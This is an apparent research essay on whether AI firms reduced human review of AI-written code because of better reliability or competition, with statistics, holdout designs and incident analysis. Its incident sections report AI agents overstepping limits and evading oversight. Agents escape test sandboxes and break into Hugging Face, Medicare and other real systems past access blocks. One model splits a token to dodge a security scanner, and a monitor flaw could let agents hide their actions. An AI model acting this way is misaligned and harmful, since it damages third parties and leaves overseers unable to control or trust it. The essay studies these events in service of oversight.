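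From June to September 2026, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges exactly doubled and the revert rate fell by 40%, total reverts would rise by 20%, for example from 20 (2% of 1,000 changes) to 24 (1.2% of 2,000). Each change had become less likely to fail, but users may have run into slightly more failures in total.

### What the guardrail permits

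The team tracks how many people approve each change, how much they comment and how long changes wait for human review. It also tracks revert and incident rates. If these rise, the team concludes that it has only moved human work from reviewing to repairing.

This sensibly protects against cuts that make things visibly worse, but it uses rates, so total failures can double when output doubles. Better models could also hide a harmful cut, as in the earlier example of two firms, because the team could drop worthwhile reviews without the revert rate rising above its old level. The fall in the revert rate suggests the team has not gone that far.

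Reverts may also have become rarer for reasons unrelated to code quality. The team puts new features behind switches, so it can turn off a faulty one without reverting anything. Agents may divide the same work into smaller changes, each less likely to cause a problem. The revert counts by He and colleagues at the mid-sized software company had similar limits.

According to @IT, the team still has no mechanism that automatically tightens approvals when reverts or incidents rise. Its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human approval. For now, people have to notice a problem and decide to restore review.

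Restoring human review could also become harder. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the Claude Code team's claim that nobody fully understands the codebase. Engineers who want to understand part of it ask Claude to explain it. If Claude's code and explanations became less reliable at the same time, reviewers would need knowledge they might no longer have.

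### Better code or better checks?

Anthropic introduced new models and new checks over the same period, so either could account for a lower revert rate. Some of its figures suggest that the checks account for much of it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced an automated reviewer. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as wrong.

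If those findings were real, about half of the pull requests still contained something worth discussing when they reached review. It is therefore unlikely that AI-written code had become so reliable that there was little left to catch. More likely, human reviewers had been missing a lot and the automated reviewer missed less. Human review could then lose its value because another check came before it, even if the error rate before review had not fallen. The models have improved since March, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much better their code is before review.

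Code can pass review sooner because the review rules changed, even if the code is no better. @IT reports that after a team changed its rules for repeat reviews, the share of its internal pull requests that passed after one round of review and fixes rose from 65% to 78%, and the average number of reviews fell from 2.08 to 1.32. Before the change, one pull request had gone through more than 50 rounds in a night. About 59% of the code that the reviewer kept flagging had been there from the first round, so the reviewer had been finding old problems a few at a time.

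Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, says in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents at claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. All of those bugs had escaped the earlier checks, so catching a third of them is a real gain. But a firm that replaces its human reviewers also needs to know how often the automated system would catch the bugs those reviewers used to catch.

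Anthropic is in a good position to measure how reliable its automated review is. The Claude Code team tests its automated reviewer every day on past changes that caused incidents or had to be reverted. Anthropic's staff also check a sample of automated approvals, and the security team tries to sneak malicious changes past new AI reviewers. The sample could be used to estimate how many errors get through, and the planted changes could be used to estimate how often the reviewers catch malicious ones, but Clinton gives no results from either.

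### Selling automated review to others

In March, Anthropic said that its review product would not approve pull requests because that was "still a human call". Anthropic's customer guide, *AI in the PR review loop*, also says to require approval from the person responsible for the code. By October, Anthropic was letting some changes to its own code merge on automated checks alone.

In November, Anthropic released a test version of Claude Ship. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) describes it as a set of agents that review pull requests, for teams whose agents write code faster than people can review it. Agents can also do the work that follows a review. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) explains how users can hand them failed tests, reviewers' comments and conflicts with other changes. If a customer also accepts an agent's approval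 for low-risk changes, nobody except the author needs to look at them.

The Claude Code team's results are a poor guide to what would happen at a company that buys the automated reviewer. The team spent months comparing it with human reviewers on the team's own files before removing the human reviewers. A customer can buy it without making that comparison, and may do so because a competitor already has.

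### Figures from other developers

OpenAI and Google do not seem to have published comparable figures on review of their own code. Both have reported how much of their new code AI writes, but those figures do not show how much of it people check. According to OpenAI's documentation for Codex, its automated reviewer refuses unsafe actions and interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row. This design is similar to auto mode's, but it does not show how often the reviewer is wrong.

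Cursor reports that its classifier leads to an interruption in about 7% of chats, compared with roughly 40% before at some large customers. This figure measures convenience and doesn't show that the classifier is reliable, since a classifier that allowed everything would cause no interruptions.

Two other software companies report different results after large increases in output. Clinton cites Intercom, which approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74, and that incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes, so each change was about as likely to cause an incident as before. Osmani had concluded in June, in *Agentic Code Review*, that AI was increasing output while making code worse and harder to review.

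### What a randomised holdout would add

The Claude Code team's account is still the clearest published case that human review fell because the AI became more reliable. The team watched for failures as it cut review, kept people reviewing the riskiest code and reported a falling revert rate. The account's main weakness, apart from the company's interest in good results, is that the team didn't keep a group of changes at the old level of review for comparison. The revert rate might have fallen further if people had kept reviewing everything.

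A randomised holdout would provide that comparison. A program would randomly send about one in ten of the changes in the classifier's low-risk tier to a human reviewer. The reviewed and unreviewed changes would have the same mix of tasks and models and go through the same automated checks, so any difference in later failures beyond chance would come from human review.

A large developer could run this test cheaply. Suppose 1% of unreviewed low-risk changes later need reverting and human review would cut that to 0.5%. The team would need about 3,000 reviewed changes and 27,000 unreviewed ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $40 each, the reviews would cost $120,000. By September, Anthropic's main codebase was receiving more than 30,000 changes a day, though not all of them would have been low-risk.

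Serious incidents are too rare to compare the two groups in a sample of this size, so experienced engineers would need to examine some changes from both groups closely, without knowing which ones a person had already reviewed. The team should also plant errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention, since inattentive reviewers would make review look less valuable than it could be.

If Anthropic kept the holdout going through several model releases, it could test the reliability explanation's claim that human review prevents fewer losses as the models improve. It could also run June's automated reviewer on a sample of September's code. Because the check would be the same for both months, a fall in findings on similar tasks would be better evidence that the code had improved.

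If a holdout showed that human review of some changes would save Anthropic more than it cost, and the company still skipped it, better reliability could not be the reason. The holdout would not show why Anthropic originally cut review.

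## What incident records can show

Serious failures are too rare for one company to learn much about them from a small experiment, so people often turn to records of incidents across the industry. But a rise or fall in the number of incidents after firms cut human review is not enough to show whether the cuts were reckless or safe.

### Why counts mislead

The number of incidents depends partly on how much work AI systems do, so the total can rise even while each task becomes less likely to go wrong.

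The number of recorded incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI then began searching old records of its agents' work. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company was spending over US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, and had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the search goes back to November 2025. A chart of incidents by date of disclosure would therefore rise steeply in late 2026 even if agents were behaving no worse.

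Reporting practices are changing too. In Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI admits that the industry has no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour by AI. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which would probably raise the count again.

Some incidents become known only months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June 2026. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, and the public heard about it two weeks after that. Anyone who counted June's incidents in July would have missed it. Because of such delays, incident counts for recent months tend to be too low, which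 makes a firm that has just cut review look safer than it is.

A simple count also gives every incident the same weight. OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026) classes a fault that stopped people from uploading files as an AI incident, though it caused only inconvenience. One break-in at a company that stores other firms' data could do more harm than a thousand such faults.

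People also grade the same incident differently. The agency that runs Medicare's systems rated its breach "low" impact, while the head of a parliamentary inquiry called it "utterly unacceptable". The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses two scales. One measures how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user allowed, and the other measures how much it tried to hide. These scales help to judge the agent but don't measure the damage.

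A steady overall incident rate can hide a rise in serious incidents. When OpenAI looked back at one training run, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed about the same, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, had risen sharply.

### Failures per unreviewed item

To judge a cut in review, a firm needs to know how many errors of each severity escape per item, both for unreviewed items and for reviewed items of similar risk. Firms usually send their riskiest work to reviewers, so a comparison that ignores risk can make review look harmful.

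In the earlier example, a firm makes 800 routine changes, of which 0.5% contain an error, and 200 delicate ones, of which 5% do. The firm reviews only the delicate changes, and its reviewers catch half of the errors. Errors remain in 2.5% of reviewed changes and 0.5% of unreviewed ones. Reviewed changes therefore fail five times as often as unreviewed ones, but without review they would have failed ten times as often.

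If reviewed and unreviewed items carry equal risk, the difference between their failure rates is the error rate times the share of errors that reviewers catch. Multiplying that difference by the loss from each failure gives the marginal value of review. This assumes that reviewers introduce no errors of their own and that people are equally likely to notice a failure in either group.

### How much a clean record proves

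Suppose a firm merges n unreviewed changes and none of them fails. If each change has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately

p = 3 / n

After 3,000 clean changes, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At Anthropic's 30,000 changes a day, 3,000 changes take less than two and a half hours, and that failure rate would mean 30 failures a day.

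Whether 3,000 clean changes are enough to justify dropping review depends on what a failure would cost. If a review costs $40 and catches half of all errors, then at a failure rate of one in 1,000, review is worth doing when a failure would cost more than $80,000. The clean record is therefore enough to drop review of a change that could at worst break a menu, but not of one that could expose every customer's password.

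Much rarer failures still matter at this scale. At 30,000 changes a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about every 33 days on average. The firm would need three million changes without a failure, or 100 days' worth, to show with 95% confidence that failures are no more common than that. A single month without a failure is weak evidence, because even at that rate there is a 37% chance of having none in 33 days.

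The bound also assumes that someone would have noticed any failure by now. If only one failure in ten has been noticed, the bound rises to 30/n. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Anthropic told the Australian inquiry it had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for incidents like OpenAI's breach of Australian government sites and found none. If every transcript counted as an opportunity for a breach and n were 100 million, the bound would be three in 100 million. But most of the transcripts probably involved no government website, so the number of opportunities was much smaller.

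Failures may not be independent. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that roughly 700 agents joined the attacks on Hugging Face. If agents can share a plan or a mistake, a thousand runs without an incident are weaker evidence of reliability than a thousand independent trials would be.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were being tested on their ability to carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. They escaped it while trying to solve the tasks, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

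OpenAI seems to have had a gap in its oversight for some time before the incident, rather than to have cut human review that used to work. It runs these tests without the safeguards in its products so that the results show everything a model can do. Its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding more than on research runs.

People had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a cyber test in which agents were misusing an internal service, but the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. After another alert on 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of the service. OpenAI shut it down, made some repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next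 day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice or act on several warnings.

A reviewer could therefore have prevented the break-in, but human review alone was not enough. Staff investigated both alerts, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding did not yet understand how important the agents' communication was. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it made that estimate after learning what to look for.

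The agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, so misconfiguration alone does not explain the attack. Competitive pressure might have made staff reluctant to stop a test, but they might also have believed that the agents were safely contained. The model behind most of the attack was never meant for release, so a rush to market is a less obvious motive.

The outside investigation was not set up to answer this question. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period began after the on-call staff decided, on 27 June, to let the test continue.

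### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

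The main cause was misconfiguration. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environments. Claude mostly assumed that the real systems it found were part of the exercise. OpenAI has also reported that a misconfigured environment at Irregular let models reach the internet, so mistakes at one supplier may have added incidents to two developers' records.

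A person watching the tests would have had a good chance of catching the problem. Anthropic says that monitoring the tests in real time or reading the logs more thoroughly could have helped. In one case, Claude went to such lengths that Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised the exercise was no longer a simulation. This is a good reason to watch such tests more closely, but it doesn't show that Anthropic used to do so and stopped.

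When the models saw signs that their targets were real, the oldest continued its attack and the newest stopped. That would fit the idea that newer models are more reliable, but Anthropic rightly warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

Anthropic's disclosure is unusually useful because it includes the total number of test runs. Six of 141,006 runs involved a breach, or about one in 23,500. With six breaches, the 95% range for that rate would normally be about one in 64,000 to one in 11,000, but the uncertainty is larger here because four of the six runs came from the same test scenario.

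Even this rate is hard to interpret. It covers runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but the danger arose when the environment was misconfigured and Claude went on to attack something real. If only 1,000 runs had taken place in misconfigured environments, the breach rate among them would have been 0.6%. Fixing the environments would bring the overall rate close to zero without making Claude any more careful.

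### The Medicare portal

In the Medicare breach, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending got into the statistics portal and retrieved non-public files. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

A live reviewer might well have stopped the Medicare breach. According to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page, the agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks, so a person could have become suspicious at several points. OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during tests and reported a later breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. The Medicare breach took 83 days to report. Faster discovery is valuable, but it does not prove that the new monitoring would have prevented the first breach.

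The agent used a weakness in the government's portal, so a misconfigured test environment was not the obvious cause. Government systems also failed to detect the intrusion, and OpenAI's strategy chief agreed that it might have gone undetected if the company had not reported it. The published accounts show a lack of live oversight in June, but not that OpenAI had reduced oversight before then.

All three cases happened while developers were training or testing models, whereas the decline in human review is best documented for ordinary software changes. The cases are therefore weak evidence about whether firms were wrong to stop reviewing routine code. But there is strong evidence in them that agents can do serious harm nobody asked for, which makes leaving agents unwatched riskier.

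### What incident databases leave out

In the AI Incident Database, an event from November 2025 is entry 1275 and the Medicare breach is entry 1707. If the editors number entries in the order they add them, the database grew by more than 400 entries in roughly ten months. This growth doesn't necessarily mean AI systems became less reliable, because the database also records deliberate misuse. Entry 1275, for example, describes a phishing campaign in which criminals allegedly used AI to impersonate government services, and a rise in such fraud wouldn't show whether companies still check their own AI's work.

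According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. We cannot calculate a failure rate from these incidents without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. METR wants developers to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

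The causes of incidents are hard to establish from public reports. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that existing databases rely on voluntary reporting and usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. To test whether a cut in human review caused an incident, investigators would also need to know who used to check the kind of action involved, when the check ended and why.

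Companies' own figures on software failures, such as those from Honeycomb and Intercom, do not show a clear trend either. Both companies sell software and chose what to publish, and their totals combine changes people reviewed with changes they did not.

### Tracing defects back to their reviews

Chan and colleagues propose a much more useful record, which they call an oversight effectiveness retrospective. An AI developer would randomly sample AI-generated work, such as pull requests, analyses of experiments and logs from monitoring training runs. For each item, the developer would record whether a person had reviewed it, what kind of review that was and how much AI had helped. It would also record any defects, how severe they were and whether they were found during review, before release or afterwards.

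The timing of discovery matters because people find more defects where they look harder. Suppose two groups of 1,000 changes carry similar risk and start with 50 defects each. Reviewers check one group and catch 25 defects. Use after release then exposes two-fifths of the remaining defects, or 10 in the reviewed group and 20 in the unreviewed group. Counting every known defect gives 35 for the reviewed group and 20 for the other, as if review had made the code worse. Counting only defects found after release gives 10 and 20, which correctly shows that review halved the number that reached release.

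Retrospectives could also show whether AI has become more reliable. Chan and colleagues note that if defects become more frequent while oversight stays constant, the need for oversight has probably increased. By the same reasoning, fewer defects under constant oversight would suggest more reliable AI, provided that the tasks have not become easier and later tests have not become worse at finding defects.

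Chan and colleagues expect retrospectives to take more work than any of their other suggestions for tracking how automation affects oversight. Companies would have to decide what counts as a defect, separate AI-written work from human work, and distinguish a quick glance from a detailed audit. Existing checks may also be better at finding human mistakes than AI mistakes. Because firms choose which items to review, retrospectives would be more convincing alongside a randomised holdout.

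Chan and colleagues propose separately recording attempts by AI systems to subvert research, including failed attempts. Developers would note how they detected each attempt and whether it seemed deliberate or the result of a misunderstanding. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they could reveal a change sooner. But a rising count might mean that agents were behaving worse or that monitors were catching more, so developers would still need to test how many attempts their monitors miss.

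### Which patterns would support each explanation

The table shows three possible results for changes of similar risk after a firm cuts review. As before, a failure costs $4,000 and a review costs $40.

| What is happening | Failures without review | Failures with review | Loss prevented by one review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes few errors | 0.4% | 0.2% | $8 |
| AI makes many errors and reviewers catch half | 3% | 1.5% | $60 |
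| AI makes many errors and reviewers catch few | 3% | 2.8% | $8 |

The first result would favour the reliability explanation, especially if both failure rates had been higher before the cut and severe failures had fallen along with minor ones. Review adds just as little in the third case, but only because reviewers miss most of the errors.

The second result would suggest that better reliability was not enough to justify the cut, because the firm would be losing $60 to save $40. It would not show that competition was responsible, since an overloaded firm with no rivals, or a manager who misjudged the risk, could produce the same result. Competition would be a more likely cause if preventable failures rose mainly in work where delays lost the firm the most business, soon after a rival had started shipping faster. Internal records showing that managers knew review was worthwhile but dropped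 it to keep up would be stronger evidence.

A fall in incidents would not show whether competitive pressure or better reliability is reducing human review, since better AI can mask the damage from dropping worthwhile review. A surge in recorded incidents after a company starts searching its old logs would not show this either. Nor would a breach like Anthropic's, where someone had left a test machine connected to the internet, because a developer with no competitors could have made the same mistake.

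## Whether review returns after failures

If firms cut human review because AI systems made fewer errors, they should restore it when errors become more common again. If they cut it because of a competitive ratchet, they should restore it only when errors are well above the level at which they dropped it. In the earlier example, a firm with no rival and an intact review team stops and restarts review at an error rate of 2%, while rivals that have dismantled their teams stop at 6% and restart only at 9%. The failures of 2026 gave several companies a reason to restore oversight, so their responses partly test the two explanations.

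### Switching rules in manufacturing

Factories have long used checks that become lighter when quality is good and stricter when it isn't. In this method, called acceptance sampling, a buyer who receives a series of batches from the same supplier inspects a sample from each one and rejects the batch if the sample contains too many defects. ISO 2859-1, an international standard for acceptance sampling, includes rules for changing how strictly the buyer inspects. The rules are meant to protect the consumer if quality gets worse and to let the buyer save on inspection (ISO, 1999). The standard also covers records and administrative procedures, not only physical goods.

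The buyer starts with normal inspection. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts the changes from there:

| From | To | When |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Reduced | The "switching score" reaches 30 |
| Reduced | Normal | The buyer rejects one batch |
| Normal | Tightened | The buyer rejects two batches out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened | Normal | Five batches in a row pass |
| Tightened | Discontinued | The buyer rejects five batches while inspection is tightened |

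A buyer who discontinues inspection stops accepting batches until the supplier has dealt with the problem. The switching score rises by two or three points with each good batch and resets to zero after a bad one, so reaching 30 takes at least ten good batches in a row. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* describes a simpler rule from an older American military standard, which required ten accepted batches in a row.

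A supplier needs ten good batches in a row to earn lighter inspection and loses it after one bad batch. A ratchet does the opposite, making review easy to lose and hard to restore. Suppose the buyer rejects 2% of a good supplier's batches. Lighter inspection then lasts 50 batches on average. If quality falls until the buyer rejects 20%, it lasts only five on average, and the supplier has an 11% chance of passing the next ten in a row to win it back. The disadvantage is that good suppliers sometimes lose lighter inspection through bad luck.

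These rules work because the buyer keeps inspecting batches. A software firm that merges changes without reading them has no rejections to count. The new edition of the standard, ISO (2026), also covers skip-lot sampling, in which the buyer accepts some batches uninspected but still samples the rest. Anthropic's Claude Code team similarly has staff check a sample of automated approvals. But the ISO standard makes the return to normal inspection compulsory and only the move to lighter inspection optional, while the team has no rule that automatically brings reviewers back after a bad sample.

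### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped and restarted work on its models several times in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an early case involving a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to post results on a public website. On another task, it split a login token in two so that a security scanner would not recognise the token.

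OpenAI withdrew access to the model and trained it to remember instructions better over long sessions. It also built an automated monitor that follows the whole session, because each step can look harmless on its own. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and the company judged all the missed ones minor. OpenAI then restored limited access.

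Here, failures did lead to more checking, but people returned only in a small role, since users only have to examine what the monitor flags. OpenAI has since adjusted the monitor to interrupt less often. This resembles a move to reduced inspection, except that the company has not published a rule for when it would tighten the monitor again.

The break-in at Hugging Face led to a larger stoppage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company halted research-cluster work that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is trained on its successes. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a larger training run stayed on hold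 until 28 August.

OpenAI's monitoring previously missed some training and test runs in which models used tools. It now covers all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated detectors pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators, and the most serious alerts go to staff in safety, security and research. If the staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

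The new rule changes how people make the decision, because uncertainty is now a reason to stop. In June, on-call staff looked into an alert and advised that the test need not stop. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But people still see only what the monitors pass on. If the monitors caught 60% of dangerous actions and staff stopped 90% of those, 46% would continue. Even if staff stopped every action the monitors caught, 40% would continue.

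The monitoring also uses a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of the amount used by the work it covers. OpenAI accepted this while competing with Anthropic, so competition had not prevented it from adding new oversight.

The September pause was shorter. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments, repaired the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October. The new arrangement, which OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes as an "offline world", cuts off the internet and so limits the damage a model can do, whether or not anyone is watching it.

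A pilot review gives some reason to doubt the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses during the review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

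OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release. The model did not meet the company's safety standards, according to a New York Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done (*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, Bloomberg, 2026).

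OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months later and days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the company widened its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. A firm that gives up a planned release is willing to lose some time to its rivals. But the decision was about whether to sell the model, and it does not show that people now check more of its work.

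### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar pauses. After finding that its models had broken into real systems, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. Both have resumed. In Anthropic's tests, a classifier now blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must follow new rules, including continuous monitoring and checking that the test environment is sealed.

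For several weeks, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments, the artificial settings where models practise tasks. Most training has resumed with a similar classifier, but some environments will stay closed until they are manually reviewed. This is the clearest case of either developer making work wait for human review, though the reviewers check training tasks, not AI output.

In an earlier case, Anthropic slowed production until checking could catch up, which an overloaded company facing competition might be expected to avoid. By spring 2026, it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Its automated system flagged suspicious ones for people to judge, but faults began to appear faster than the company could fix them. In April, it froze all changes to the environments it was using and spent about a month rebuilding the review process. It flagged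 more than 10% of those environments and put the flagged ones back into use only once they were fixed.

Some reviewers also made mistakes, dismissing correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. Bringing reviewers back does little good if they dismiss problems the automated system has already found. Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss.

In the same month, Anthropic began moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. This was almost four months before it disclosed the breaches, so it cannot have been a response to them. The engineers were strengthening the company's defences, not reviewing AI output. The move resembles a switching rule in one respect, because each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. Most had done so by early summer. Anthropic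 admits that the effort overlooked its tests of models, especially those run by outside companies, where the breaches had happened.

Competition did not stop OpenAI or Anthropic from slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes how the two companies seemed to diverge in mid-August, when both were preparing to go public. OpenAI announced its pause just after Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) contrasts that statement with the pauses Anthropic disclosed two weeks later. Those pauses had lasted several weeks, so Anthropic may already have paused some training when OpenAI appeared to be the only one doing so.

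Anthropic disclosed another delay in its October filing for a share sale. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company put off the first stage of training a new model for more than a month while it improved protection against theft. The company warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. But this pause also protected its business, since a rival that stole the model would save years of work. Competition can therefore also be a reason to pause.

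### When monitors return instead of people

A pause stops work temporarily, but it does not determine how much human review follows. Most of the checking that both companies added after the pauses was automated, with people called in when a monitor raised an alarm.

The amount of material is one reason. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for breaches had missed one from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a simpler scan had flagged. People spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed about 767,000 hours, or some 380 working years. A company with no rivals would not have asked people to read them either, so using an automated reviewer here is not evidence of a ratchet.

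A more basic problem with using these cases as a test is that neither company seems to have had thorough human review of this work and then cut it. Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated checks on a sample of test transcripts after the tests had finished, and OpenAI did not monitor some runs at all. The failures led both companies to add new oversight. This is evidence that developers in a race will sometimes slow down and put more resources into safety, but it doesn't show whether a firm that has stopped reviewing routine code would start again.

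### Amazon's disputed approval rule

Amazon seemed to offer a closer test. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages in one week in March 2026, including one that blocked checkout and account access for six hours. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites a Financial Times report that an internal briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" to changes made with AI. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change.

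Amazon denies this. It told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that junior and mid-level engineers do not need this approval. Press accounts also differ on what the rule was. TechRadar's *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off* reports that it also covers senior engineers, and Legal Insurrection's *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents* suggests the measures were temporary. Nobody seems to have published evidence on whether such a rule was still in force after 90 days.

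Even if the reports are right, Amazon has an unusually strong incentive to restore review. It loses sales whenever its checkout is down, so it suffers much of the harm from its own errors. A firm whose errors mostly harm other people has less reason to restore review.

Evidence from elsewhere is limited. The engineer Chen and Stratton interviewed described a similar approval rule introduced after outages at another company. Human review of agent-written code has also returned on a larger scale in the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, but that trend does not show whether failures were the reason.

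### Why the simple test can mislead

Review can return even while competition is still keeping it too low. Suppose two rivals have review teams but are not using them, because the error rate is 4% and the business they would lose by reviewing has raised the error rate above which review is worthwhile to 6%. Then a breach at one firm makes headlines, and for the next few months each escaped error costs $7,000 instead of $4,000 because customers are nervous and regulators are paying attention. A review now prevents an average of $140 in losses and costs the firm $120 in fees and lost business, so both firms resume. When the attention fades, they stop again. The error rate was 4% throughout, so the return of review was not a response to rising errors.

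Publicity does not explain every case in 2026. Anthropic froze its training environments, and OpenAI withdrew its long-horizon model, before the public knew about the break-in at Hugging Face. But both companies described these decisions afterwards, when they had good reason to show that they act on warnings. Warnings that did not lead to a pause are harder to learn about. OpenAI's decision in June to let a test continue became public because of the breach that followed.

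Human review can stay low after failures even without competition, so it is a mistake to blame competition whenever review fails to return. Suppose a government office, which has no competitors, lets its AI system send letters about benefits and no longer employs the people who used to check them. If the letters get worse, review could stay low for any of several reasons. The office has to hire and train new staff before it can check the letters properly. Its remaining staff may catch fewer errors than the old reviewers did, which makes each review less useful. The office might also have an automated check that catches more errors than its staff ever did.

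### How large an increase, and for how long

A better test compares the drop in errors that ended review with the rise that brings it back. Suppose a firm reviews when its error rate is 3% and stops when the rate falls to 2%. If the firm resumes when the rate returns to 3%, the decline in review was reversible. If it waits until the rate reaches 5%, it took a three-point rise to restore review after a one-point drop ended it, which is strong evidence that something is keeping the firm from resuming review.

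Competition is not the only thing that can raise the restart point. In the earlier example, the cost of rebuilding a review team raises it by three percentage points whether or not the firm has a rival. A firm's response to its rival is better evidence of competition. If being the only firm to review is especially costly, a firm may resume as soon as its rival does, even though its own error rate has not changed. Lost skill would not produce that pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic paused within weeks of each other, but each had just discovered breaches by its own models, so it is unclear whether either was following the other.

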